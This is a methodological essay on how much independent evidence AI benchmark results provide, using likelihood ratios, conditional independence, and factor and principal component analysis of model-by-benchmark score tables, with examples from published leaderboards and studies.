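# How much independent evidence rising AI benchmark curves provide

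## What makes several benchmark results independent evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare AI models. Newer models tend to beat older ones on most benchmarks at once. Some people conclude from these rising curves that AI is improving in general, or that it is improving at a certain speed. Others go further and infer that progress will reach tasks nobody has tested, or that a particular model has become dangerous. How well the curves support each conclusion depends on how independent they are, since twenty curves can provide anywhere from twenty separate pieces of evidence to barely more than one.

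Google's launch of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 shows how developers typically present benchmark results. Google DeepMind published a table of 20 benchmarks comparing the model with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one rival each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on all but SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing software, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% to its 76.2%. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) concluded from a handful of such scores that the model reliably solves complex problems "across a vast array of topics". But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models in tables of this kind, even though the benchmarks are supposed to measure different things. It is therefore unclear how much independent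 evidence the 19 top scores provide.

### Likelihood ratios

A result is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable from the loaded die (1/3 against 1/6), so throwing one doubles the odds that the die is loaded. Any other number multiplies those odds by 4/5. Alan Turing multiplied odds this way in codebreaking in 1941, and statisticians now call the multiplier a Bayes factor.

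Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and five benchmark results are each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243. The odds become 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, which is a probability of about 96%.

Now suppose that all five results repeat one underlying fact, as five newspapers might print the same agency report. Once the first has appeared, the other four are certain to follow whether the claim is true or false, so each of those four has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio of all five is therefore 3 to 1. The odds become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, and the probability is only 25%.

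Most real cases lie between these two. The general rule is to judge each new result given the ones already in hand. For two results E₁ and E₂ and a claim H:

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{not } H)}$$

The second fraction on the right shrinks towards 1 as the second result becomes a repeat of the first.

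| How the five results relate | Combined ratio | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 243 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| First worth 3, each later one worth 1.5 | 15.2 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| Two groups, repeats within each group | 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| All repeat one fact | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Statisticians often express the middle rows as an effective sample size, the number of independent results that would be worth as much.

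*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives an example of partial dependence in which two friends both predict a storm. The first friend's prediction raises the probability of a storm from 50% to 68%. The second friend's prediction raises it to 82% if the friends read different weather reports, but only to 76% if they read the same one. The second prediction therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 to 1 with a separate source and 1.5 to 1 with a shared one. Sharing a source considerably weakens the second prediction as evidence, but the prediction still adds some because each friend might have misread or misreported the forecast.

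### Correlated scores can still be independent evidence

A score matrix is a table of benchmark scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Two columns correlate when the models that score high in one tend to score high in the other. A statistician can infer a latent factor from the way many columns vary together. This unobserved quantity summarises the shared pattern but does not by itself identify its cause. Correlated benchmarks are not necessarily redundant, and much of the confusion about rising benchmark curves comes from assuming that they are.

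An example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), shows why. The two lead actors in a travelling theatre troupe each fall ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 3% of nights, but this happens on more than 7%. They eat at the same restaurants, and the food is bad one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 80% on those nights and 10% on other nights. Bad food is a common cause of the two illnesses, and it fully explains the correlation. Once we know whether the food was bad, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is.

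Although the two illnesses are correlated, they are independent evidence about whether the food was bad, so their likelihood ratios multiply in full. Each illness is eight times as likely after bad food as after good, and the two together are 64 times as likely (0.64 against 0.01). Observing both raises the probability of bad food from 10% to 88%.

As Good notes, multiplication requires conditional independence, which means that the results are independent given that the claim is true and also given that it is false. The five benchmark results illustrate this if each has a 75% chance of being favourable when the claim is true and a 25% chance when it is false. Before any testing, the chance of a favourable first result is 30%. After one favourable result, the chance of a second is 37.5%, and after four, the chance of a fifth is 70%. An observer could by then have guessed the fifth result,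 but it still triples the odds on the claim, because the earlier results help predict it only by making the claim more probable. The same applies to a score matrix. Able models do well on both of two benchmarks and weak models do badly on both, so the columns correlate even when each benchmark's errors (the gaps between models' actual scores and those expected from their ability) are independent of the other's.

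Jurors' votes are less independent as evidence when they share a cause other than the defendant's guilt or innocence. In *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) give the example of jurors who are more lenient in sunny weather. Even when the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence of sunshine, and therefore evidence that other jurors will acquit too. In their model, circumstances make some cases "easy", so that each juror is more often right than wrong, and others "hard", so that each is more often wrong than right. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the proportion of easy cases. If one case in five is hard, even a jury of thousands reaches the correct majority only about 80% of the time.

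Even a small chance of a shared flaw greatly weakens the evidence in the benchmark example. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flaw that makes all five results favourable regardless of the truth, such as a faulty grading program or contamination, where benchmark questions or answers got into the model's training data. The combined ratio then drops from 243 to about 3.1, and the final probability from 96% to 26%. A single favourable result would have given a ratio of 2.4, so the other four add very little. The ratio peaks at 4.2 after three favourable results and then declines, because an unbroken run from such noisy tests increasingly suggests the flaw. With a 1% chance of the flaw, the five results give a ratio of about 22 and a probability of 71%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a modest doubt about every result matters more than a large doubt about one.

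The philosopher François Claveau takes up a definition of varied evidence: evidence is varied to the extent that its parts do not share potential reasons for being unreliable. The results in AI release tables share many such reasons. One is the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools. Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 4 Neon lists the coding benchmark SWE-sweep twice, with different harnesses. Neon scores 39.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol 8.3% with the providers' own harnesses, but they score 12.8% and 11.6% with one called Mini-SWE, which reduces Neon's lead from about 31 points to about one. When one harness runs several benchmarks, any quirk in it moves all of their scores together. The table also includes two composite indices, which combine scores from other benchmarks, so any benchmark that is part of a composite and also has its own row counts twice.

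Repeating a test can rule out some sources of error but not others. On the day Gemini 3 launched, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Google DeepMind had reported 37.5%. The agreement makes a mistake in Google's own testing unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that leaked questions raised both scores, since both testers used the same exam.

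Dependent results are occasionally better evidence than independent ones. Pilditch and colleagues describe a finding by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann about instruments of unknown quality. Two positive readings from one instrument raise confidence that it measures something at all, and this can outweigh the benefit of a reading from a second, equally unproven instrument. A new benchmark that might be mostly noise is an instrument of this kind.

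### Four claims, and the dependence that matters for each

Because independence always means independence given some claim, the same results can be strong evidence for one conclusion and weak evidence for another.

The claim that models are getting better in general is the easiest to support. Correlation between scores does not weaken it if the cause is ability, but errors that raise many scores together can, including the publisher's choice of which results to report. Gemini 3 Pro led on 19 of the 20 benchmarks in Google's table, but on only five of the ten evaluations in Artificial Analysis's own set. Different rivals and settings may account for some of the gap, so it does not prove selective reporting. The evidence for improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro is stronger. Gemini 3 Pro did better in all 20 rows of Google's table. The tasks were as different as locating items on a screen (from 11.4%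 to 72.7%) and running a simulated vending-machine business (from a net worth of $574 to $5,478), and few flaws would inflate both results.

It is harder to get independent evidence about the speed of progress. All the benchmark curves plot the same few models with the same release dates, so one unusually strong release bends every curve upward in the same month, and twenty curves then record a single event. The curves also share a problem of scale. The essay *General capability* argues that if scores only rank models, they cannot show how fast AI is progressing or whether it is accelerating. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro, the score on the contest-mathematics benchmark MathArena Apex rose from 0.5% to 23.4%, while the score on a multilingual question set rose from 89.5% to 91.8%. Both scores improved, but there is no common unit for comparing the sizes of the improvements, and adding more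 benchmarks of the same kind does not supply one.

Whether progress extends to untested tasks depends on why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers raise all of them because customers want them all, using separate data and effort for each.

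How much the results support a prediction about a new task depends on how strongly general improvement affects success on that task. Suppose that five independent results have raised the probability of general improvement from 10% to 96%, and that they bear on the new task only through general improvement. In a deep world, success on the new task might be 95% likely with general improvement and 20% likely without it, so the results raise the probability of success from 28% to 92%. In a contingent world, success might be 60% likely with general improvement and 50% likely without it, so the same results raise the probability only from 51% to 60%. The results multiply the odds of general improvement by 243, but they multiply the odds of success on the new task by about 32 in the deep world and 1.4 in the contingent world. More results of the same kind could barely raise the probability of success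 in the contingent world, because it would be 60% even if general improvement were certain.

Epoch AI found that Claude models did relatively well on tasks that require acting over many steps and relatively badly on vision and mathematics, which it took as a slight sign of the contingent world. However, Epoch AI's later essay *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they probably never trained on. They also program nearly as well in obscure computer languages as in common ones. These findings rule out the extreme contingent view, but puzzles and programs both have answers that are easy to check. So do most classic benchmarks, which Epoch AI describes as usually text only, easy to grade and quick to complete. Benchmarks that share these traits can all be wrong for the same reason about a task that is visual,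 long or hard to judge, even if their questions cover many subjects.

The fourth claim, that a given model has crossed a danger threshold, concerns one model and one kind of ability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. For this claim, the worrying shared errors often lower scores. Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, affects every test they run. If they elicit poorly, five reassuring results may all reflect that same failure. Gemini 4 Neon's SWE-sweep scores show how large the effect can be. The model would have been well above a 25% threshold with one harness and well below it with the other. Testing before release may also miss what a model can learn afterwards. Epoch AI notes that such tests cannot set an upper limit on the dangerous abilities of a model that improves at a task through repeated attempts,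 although models that repeatedly played a long strategy game have so far shown little or no such improvement.

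## Assembling a table of models and benchmark scores

Any estimate of how much benchmarks overlap starts from a table of models and their scores, and no complete table exists. Whoever assembles one has to choose the models, the date range and the benchmarks, then decide whose scores to use, whether to rescale them and how to handle empty cells. Each choice can raise or lower the correlations between benchmarks, and the choice of models can even reverse their sign.

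Epoch AI measured the rank correlations between benchmarks in its own collection of scores. Rank correlation compares the order in which two benchmarks place the same models, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. The page's summary gives 17 benchmarks, but its methods section gives 15 and swaps the two category figures. The companion post, Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, also gives 15 benchmarks and matches the category figures reported here. Benchmarks on different subjects therefore rank models almost as similarly as benchmarks on the same subject do, although the "other" category covers varied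 subjects, which may lower the within-category figure.

The study is limited because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. Five models can appear in 120 possible orders, and 14 give a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with any fixed order. Two unrelated benchmarks would therefore look strongly correlated about 12% of the time. The median of all 105 pairs is steadier than any single pair, but the pairs reuse many of the same models, so their errors don't cancel as fully as they would in 105 separate studies.

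### Which models

The largest public score tables come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which the company Hugging Face ran thousands of downloadable models through the same six benchmarks. Many of the entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this pseudo-replication. It makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases them towards the largest model families. In the extreme case of a table with 50 variants of one weak model and 50 of one strong model, almost any two benchmarks would correlate nearly perfectly, but the 100 rows would in effect compare only two models.

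Developers don't always disclose which model they started from, but anyone who has two models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can test whether the models share an ancestor. The units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so two models trained from scratch have unrelated orders, while a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each unit in one model to the most similar unit in the other and check whether the matches fall in the same positions. They tested the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The test worked even on Llemma, which its developers made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

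This method doesn't help with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It also treats two models as independent whenever they began from different random weights, even if they share training data or one was trained on the other's outputs. Such models may well have the same strengths and gaps. The practical substitute is to record each model's developer and family, and treat a family as one group. On the leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues found that the contributor's identity accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for architecture and 2% for tuning type.

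A single model can also take up several rows, one for each reasoning setting. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) keeps one setting per model, usually the one its developer features, because one setting's scores would otherwise predict another's almost exactly. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" analysis uses each model's best score on each benchmark, which also removes the duplicates but can combine results from different settings in one row.

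### How the choice of models reversed a correlation

Two of the leaderboard's six benchmarks are MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long passages such as murder mysteries. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that scores on the two correlate positively across the whole leaderboard but negatively in a subset of 188 models. The subset contains the models with public scores for each part of each benchmark, and over-represents well-known models relative to obscure variants.

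| Models | Number | Rank correlation | After adjusting for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole leaderboard | 4,576 | about +0.5 | +0.32 (3,502 models of known size) |
| Subset | 188 | −0.635 | −0.625 |
| Subset, 14–35 billion parameters | 111 | −0.682 | |
| Subset, over 35 billion parameters | 50 | −0.298 | |

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to size, measured by the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in a model. Larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, so a table that runs from tiny models to huge ones will show a positive correlation. Adjusting for size lowers the leaderboard's correlation from about 0.5 to 0.32 but barely changes the negative correlation in the subset. The gap between the two correlations shrinks only from about 1.14 to 0.95. The correlation was also positive in all seven other slices of the leaderboard that Sha and Zhao tried, including slices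 by size.

Sha and Zhao suggest that selection or training style accounts for the rest, and a study by Hardy and colleagues offers some support for training style. The study split each leaderboard score into general ability and a part specific to the benchmark. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, was associated with a gain of 0.29 in the part specific to MATH and a loss of 1.03 in the part specific to MuSR. Models without this training showed the opposite pattern, with −0.61 for MATH and +0.70 for MuSR. A tenfold increase in size changed the two parts by only 0.13 and 0.04. A group of similar-sized models that differ mainly in their training could therefore show a negative correlation. Nobody has tested whether the 188 models are such a group, and the estimated effect of instruction tuning was much less stable for MuSR than for MATH.

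Some correlations vary much less from one group of models to another. BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions, have a rank correlation of 0.96 across the leaderboard, and Sha and Zhao found values from 0.88 to 0.97 in their seven slices. Recomputing a correlation in several groups of models takes little effort and helps show whether it is stable.

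### Which dates

Including models with a wide range of release dates raises the correlations between benchmarks, because old models do badly on nearly everything and new ones do well. Suppose scores on two benchmarks are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, but the average scores on both rise in step from year to year. If differences between years make up three quarters of the variance in each benchmark's scores, the correlation across the whole table will be 0.75.

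The second limit of Epoch AI's correlation study is that a wide range of model release dates can raise the correlations between benchmarks. Its scores for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank the newer of those two models higher. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so there is more room for other benchmarks to rank them differently. Epoch AI adds that the date range helps explain the high correlations for METR Time Horizons and for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, on which current models do differ.

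Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, computed correlations among four benchmarks for models released in different periods. The mean correlation was 0.90 among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 0.43 among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, but the contrast shows how much a result can depend on the range of release dates. Models released close together, or chosen because they are the best available, also often differ so little in ability that noise hides a real relationship.

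### Which benchmarks

Two versions of one benchmark will usually correlate strongly because they share questions or methods. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single capability scale that Epoch AI fits to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, includes old and new versions of two FrontierMath question sets. In a study of correlations, each pair of versions would add a correlation that is almost guaranteed, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one column per benchmark family. Composite indices cause the same problem. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the individual benchmarks, which it notes is expected because the index is built from them.

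The set of useful benchmarks changes over time. A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Krakauer sets this threshold at scores above 90%. Replacing saturated benchmarks with new ones keeps the table informative, but a change in the average correlation from one year to the next may then be due to the new benchmarks rather than the new models. Anyone studying change over time should also report results for a fixed set of benchmarks, even a small one.

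### Whose scores

How an error affects the correlations depends on where it falls in the table. If a developer uses generous test settings throughout, the scores in its model's whole row rise, which tends to raise the correlations. Random errors in single cells lower them. An error that adds the same number of points to every score in a column has no effect.

The same model can get quite different scores from different testers. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was announced with a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Using only one tester's scores reduces these differences but leaves many cells empty. Epoch AI's database therefore combines its own scores with scores collected from elsewhere, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that the collected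 scores generally come from different harnesses, even within one benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos choose among scores using a fixed order of preference that begins with the developer's announcement and its system card (a safety and performance report) and ends with public leaderboards. This makes the choice reproducible but fills much of the table with developers' own figures, which may be optimistic or selective.

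Differences in test settings can be far larger than differences between models. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark's software cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while still reasoning, so the software recorded an empty answer. Fixing this and related settings raised Qwen3.6's score by 85.9 percentage points. With common settings across all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Two pairs of similar tasks also ranked the models quite differently, largely because one task in each pair gave partial credit and the other did not. Someone who saw only the low correlations between the paired tasks might have concluded that they measured different skills.

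A scoring error can affect some models in a column more than others. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (Hugging Face, February 2025) reports that mathematics scoring on the Open LLM Leaderboard had been broken and that Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted by then. Copies of the leaderboard downloaded before and after the fix could therefore have different MATH scores, and different correlations between MATH and the other benchmarks.

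### Which transformation

On a percentage scale, models bunch together near 0% and 100%. An easy benchmark may already be flat while a hard one is still rising, so the relationship between them is a curve, which an ordinary (Pearson) correlation understates. The logit transformation often straightens it. For a score of *s* percent:

$$\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{100-s}$$

The formula stretches the two ends of the scale. A rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the remaining errors, counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 67%. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% would become infinite, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos first change them to slightly above 0% or slightly below 100%. They don't transform ratings without a fixed maximum, such as chess-style Elo ratings. They compared seven transformations by how well each helped predict missing scores, and the best few were almost tied.

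The logit cannot recover information that a saturated benchmark no longer contains. On a test of 100 questions, the measured score of a model with a true score of 97% will typically vary by about 1.7 points by chance, so the order of models between 96% and 98% is mostly luck. If chance makes up half the variance in a benchmark's column of scores, its correlations with other columns fall by about 30%. The logit can make this worse because it gives one lucky answer near the ceiling the weight of 17 answers in the middle of the scale.

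Rank correlations are the same with or without the logit, because it changes the distances between models but not their order. Epoch AI chose them because it expected curved relationships. Rank correlations still count a model as ahead when its lead is due to luck. They also discard the size of the gaps between models, which some later methods need. For example, principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. It gives extra weight to benchmarks with widely spread scores unless the analyst first rescales every column to have the same variance.

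### What to do with empty cells

Most cells in such a table are empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with 188 models and 316 benchmarks but had scores for only 7.6% of the combinations. They merged duplicates and then required at least 15 scores per model and 8 per benchmark, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Requiring 16 scores per benchmark would have raised that share to 47.6% but left only 53 models and 53 benchmarks. Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks is 42% full, but only 19 of the models have scores on all five core benchmarks.

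Scores are missing for systematic reasons. Testers rarely run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones, popular models get more tests, and developers may leave out their weaker results. An analyst who keeps only complete rows avoids guessing missing scores but ends up with a small and unusual group of models, much as the 188-model subset differed from the full leaderboard. Computing each correlation from all the models scored on both benchmarks, as Epoch AI did, keeps more data, but each correlation then describes a different group of models. The difference between a correlation of 0.6 and one of 0.8 may therefore come entirely from which models were included.

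The alternative is to fill the empty cells with estimates, which is called imputation. The simplest estimate is the column's average. If half the cells in each of two columns are missing at random and the analyst fills them this way, a true correlation of 0.8 drops to about 0.4. Sha and Zhao used averages where fewer than 5% of the entries were missing, so the distortion was small.

Epoch AI used nearest neighbours to fill in missing scores for its "Claudiness" analysis. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and applied the logit. It then filled each empty cell with the average score of the five most similar models, giving closer models more weight. This method assumes that models with similar results on shared tests would have similar results on others. A model that is strong at coding and mathematics but has never taken a vision test will therefore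 receive a good vision score if its neighbours have one, even if it handles images poorly. The filled cells then make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

An earlier method, from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), builds in this assumption even more directly. It fills the missing cells with column averages, finds the first principal component, re-estimates those cells from it, and repeats until the estimates settle. The estimates then follow a single shared pattern, so a later search for such a pattern will partly find what the method put there. The problem grows as more cells are missing. With 77% missing, estimates outnumber real scores by more than three to one.

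The standard check is to hide some known scores and see how well the method recovers them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined the logit transformation with a model of two shared patterns and recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. But this check covers only the combinations of model and benchmark that somebody chose to test and report, and the method may do worse on the rest. Recomputing the main correlations from observed scores alone is therefore worthwhile.

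### What to record

- For each model: the exact version, release date, developer, known base model and reasoning setting.
- For each benchmark: the version, number of questions, maximum score, and any overlap with other columns.
- For each score: the source, the test date and whether the developer or someone else ran the test.
- For each test setup: the prompt and chat format, sampling settings, output limit, stopping rule, tools and harness, and the rules for extracting, scoring and averaging answers, including how unreadable answers count.
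- For each correlation: the number of shared models, their range of release dates and the type of correlation.
- For the table as a whole: the rules for dropping rows and columns, the transformation, the share of cells filled by imputation and the method used, with the original table kept alongside the completed one.

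## Finding the factors that benchmarks share

Twenty benchmarks have 190 pairwise correlations, too many to interpret one at a time. Principal component analysis (PCA) and factor analysis reduce them to a few underlying patterns. Researchers using these methods have reported one, three or eight factors in language models' scores. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers do the analysis, as a small example can show.

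Suppose many models have taken two mathematics tests and two coding tests. Tests of the same subject correlate at 0.8, and tests of different subjects at 0.6:

| | Maths A | Maths B | Coding A | Coding B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

### Principal component analysis

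After the analyst rescales every column to a variance of 1, PCA finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests. Each component's variance is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests.

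In the example, the first component gives all four tests a weight of 0.5. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.0, which is 75% of the total of 4. The second component gives the mathematics tests a weight of 0.5 and the coding tests −0.5, so it separates models that are relatively good at mathematics from those relatively good at coding. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6, or 15% of the total. Each of the last two components contrasts the two tests of one subject and has an eigenvalue of 0.2, or 5%.

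A test's loading on a component is its correlation with that component, which equals the test's weight times the square root of the component's eigenvalue. All four tests load at 0.87 on the first component. The mathematics tests load at 0.39 on the second, and the coding tests at −0.39.

The size of the first component cannot show whether the four tests measure one thing or fall into smaller groups. Here the first component explains 75% of the variance, but it would explain the same share if every pair of tests correlated at 0.67, with no groups among them.

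### Factor analysis

Factor analysis starts from a model of how the scores arise. Each score is a sum of contributions from a few shared factors, plus a part specific to that test. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation matrix *R* then has the form

$$R = \Lambda\Lambda' + \Psi$$

Here Λ is a table of loadings with one row per test and one column per factor, and Λ′ is that table with its rows and columns swapped. Ψ has the variance specific to each test on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The correlation between two tests is therefore the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. The sum of a test's squared loadings is its communality, the share of its variance that comes from the shared factors.

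Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, describe a standard way to estimate the loadings, called principal axis factoring:

1. Guess each test's communality, usually as the share of its variance that the other tests can predict. In the example, this is 0.67.
2. Replace the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with these guesses.
3. Find the largest eigenvalues of the new matrix, one for each factor wanted, and calculate the loadings from them as in PCA.
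4. Add up the squared loadings to get new communalities, and repeat until they stop changing.

With two factors, the communalities in the example go from 0.67 to 0.73 to 0.77 and settle at 0.80. All four tests load at 0.84 on the first factor. On the second, the mathematics tests load at 0.32 and the coding tests at −0.32. These loadings reproduce the correlations exactly, since the squares are 0.7 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8 within a subject and differ by 0.6 across subjects. (Six correlations are too few to determine two unrestricted factors, so this solution depends on treating the four tests alike. Analysts usually want at least three tests per factor.)

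With only one factor, the loadings are all 0.82 and the model predicts a correlation of 0.67 for every pair of benchmarks. That is too low for pairs in the same subject and too high for pairs in different subjects. The factor still accounts for 67% of the variance, so the poor fit to the individual correlations, rather than the variance explained, reveals the missing group.

### Rotation

The equation doesn't determine a unique set of loadings. An analyst can rotate the factors, which means replacing them with new combinations of themselves, without changing the correlations they predict. The usual aim is for each factor to load strongly on a few tests and weakly on the rest, which makes it easier to name. Varimax, a common method, keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin lets them correlate. All four of these descriptions fit the example perfectly:

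| Description | Loadings of the maths tests | Loadings of the coding tests | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor and a maths–coding contrast | 0.84 and 0.32 | 0.84 and −0.32 | 70% and 10% |
| Two uncorrelated factors (varimax) | 0.82 and 0.37 | 0.37 and 0.82 | 40% each |
| Two factors that correlate at 0.75 | 0.89 and 0 | 0 and 0.89 | 80% together |
| General factor and one factor per subject | 0.77 and 0.45 | 0.77 and 0.45 | 60%, 10% and 10% |

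The general factor accounts for 70% of the variance in the first description and 60% in the last, and it does not appear in the other two. A study that reports several rotated factors may therefore have found the same correlations as one that reports a single large general factor.

### What speaks for each method

PCA can be used without a theory of how scores arise, and its components are unique apart from their signs, as long as no two eigenvalues are equal. Each component is an exact weighted sum of observed scores, which makes PCA useful for compressing a table. But PCA mixes variance that tests share with variance specific to one test. If four tests all correlate at 0.25, the first component accounts for 44% of the variance, although a single common factor explains only 25%. The gap narrows as more tests are added. With 44 such tests, the first component accounts for 27%.

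Factor analysis is better than PCA for finding what benchmarks have in common. A benchmark unrelated to all the others would get its own component in PCA, but a communality of zero in factor analysis. But factor analysis also sets aside everything specific to one benchmark, including real abilities that no other benchmark in the table tests. If a table has only one vision benchmark, visual skill is included in Ψ together with random error.

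Maimon and colleagues tried both PCA and factor analysis on the same scores and preferred factor analysis. They compared the results with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of their eight factor scores correlated with the ratings at 0.73, while the equivalent average from PCA correlated at 0.28. This is weak evidence against PCA, because an unweighted average counts the smallest component as much as the largest. A plain average of the original task scores correlated more strongly than either, at about 0.86.

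### How many factors to keep

Kaiser's rule, the simplest and most widely known, keeps only components with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component with a smaller eigenvalue captures less variance than a single test. In the four-test example, it keeps the first component (3.0) and discards the second (0.6), which separates mathematics from coding. With two tests per subject, the second eigenvalue exceeds 1 only if the correlation within subjects is more than twice the correlation across them. When the correlation across subjects is 0.6, the correlation within them would have to exceed 1.2, which is impossible.

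The outcome also depends on how many tests of each kind the table includes. If it has five mathematics tests and five coding tests, with the same correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the second eigenvalue is 1.2 and the rule keeps both groups.

Kaiser's rule tends to keep too many factors when there are many benchmarks and few models. A table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns has roughly 18 eigenvalues above 1, the largest around 3.3, because some columns correlate by chance.

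Parallel analysis replaces the fixed threshold of 1 with thresholds that allow for chance. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size as the real one and computes their eigenvalues. The analyst then keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds a cutoff, usually the average or 95th percentile of the eigenvalues of the same rank in the random tables.

Standard parallel analysis would still discard the second group in the four-test example. With 100 models, the second eigenvalue from random data is about 1.1, well above the example's 0.6. The four eigenvalues must add up to 4, so a first component of 3.0 leaves only 1.0 for the other three, whereas random data leave about 2.8. A strong general factor can therefore reduce the eigenvalues of real but smaller factors below those from random data.

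Another version of parallel analysis puts estimated communalities on the diagonal of the correlation matrix, as factor analysis does. The second eigenvalue is then about 0.27. Random tables with 100 models give roughly 0.1, so the analyst would keep both factors. With 30 models, the random value rises to about 0.2, and the second factor becomes hard to tell from chance.

### Early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public test suite. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances goodness of fit against the number of factors, and rotated the result with oblimin. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text).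 Together these accounted for about 82% of the variance, and the largest accounted for 33%.

The sample of 29 models was very small for 27 tasks. OpenAI and Cohere had made 17 of the models, many of them different sizes of the same system. The CFI, a standard index of fit, was 0.70, but analysts usually want at least 0.95. A Bayesian analysis, which is more reliable with small samples, also gave three factors with similar loadings, but it used the same models and tasks, so it could not correct for an unusual sample.

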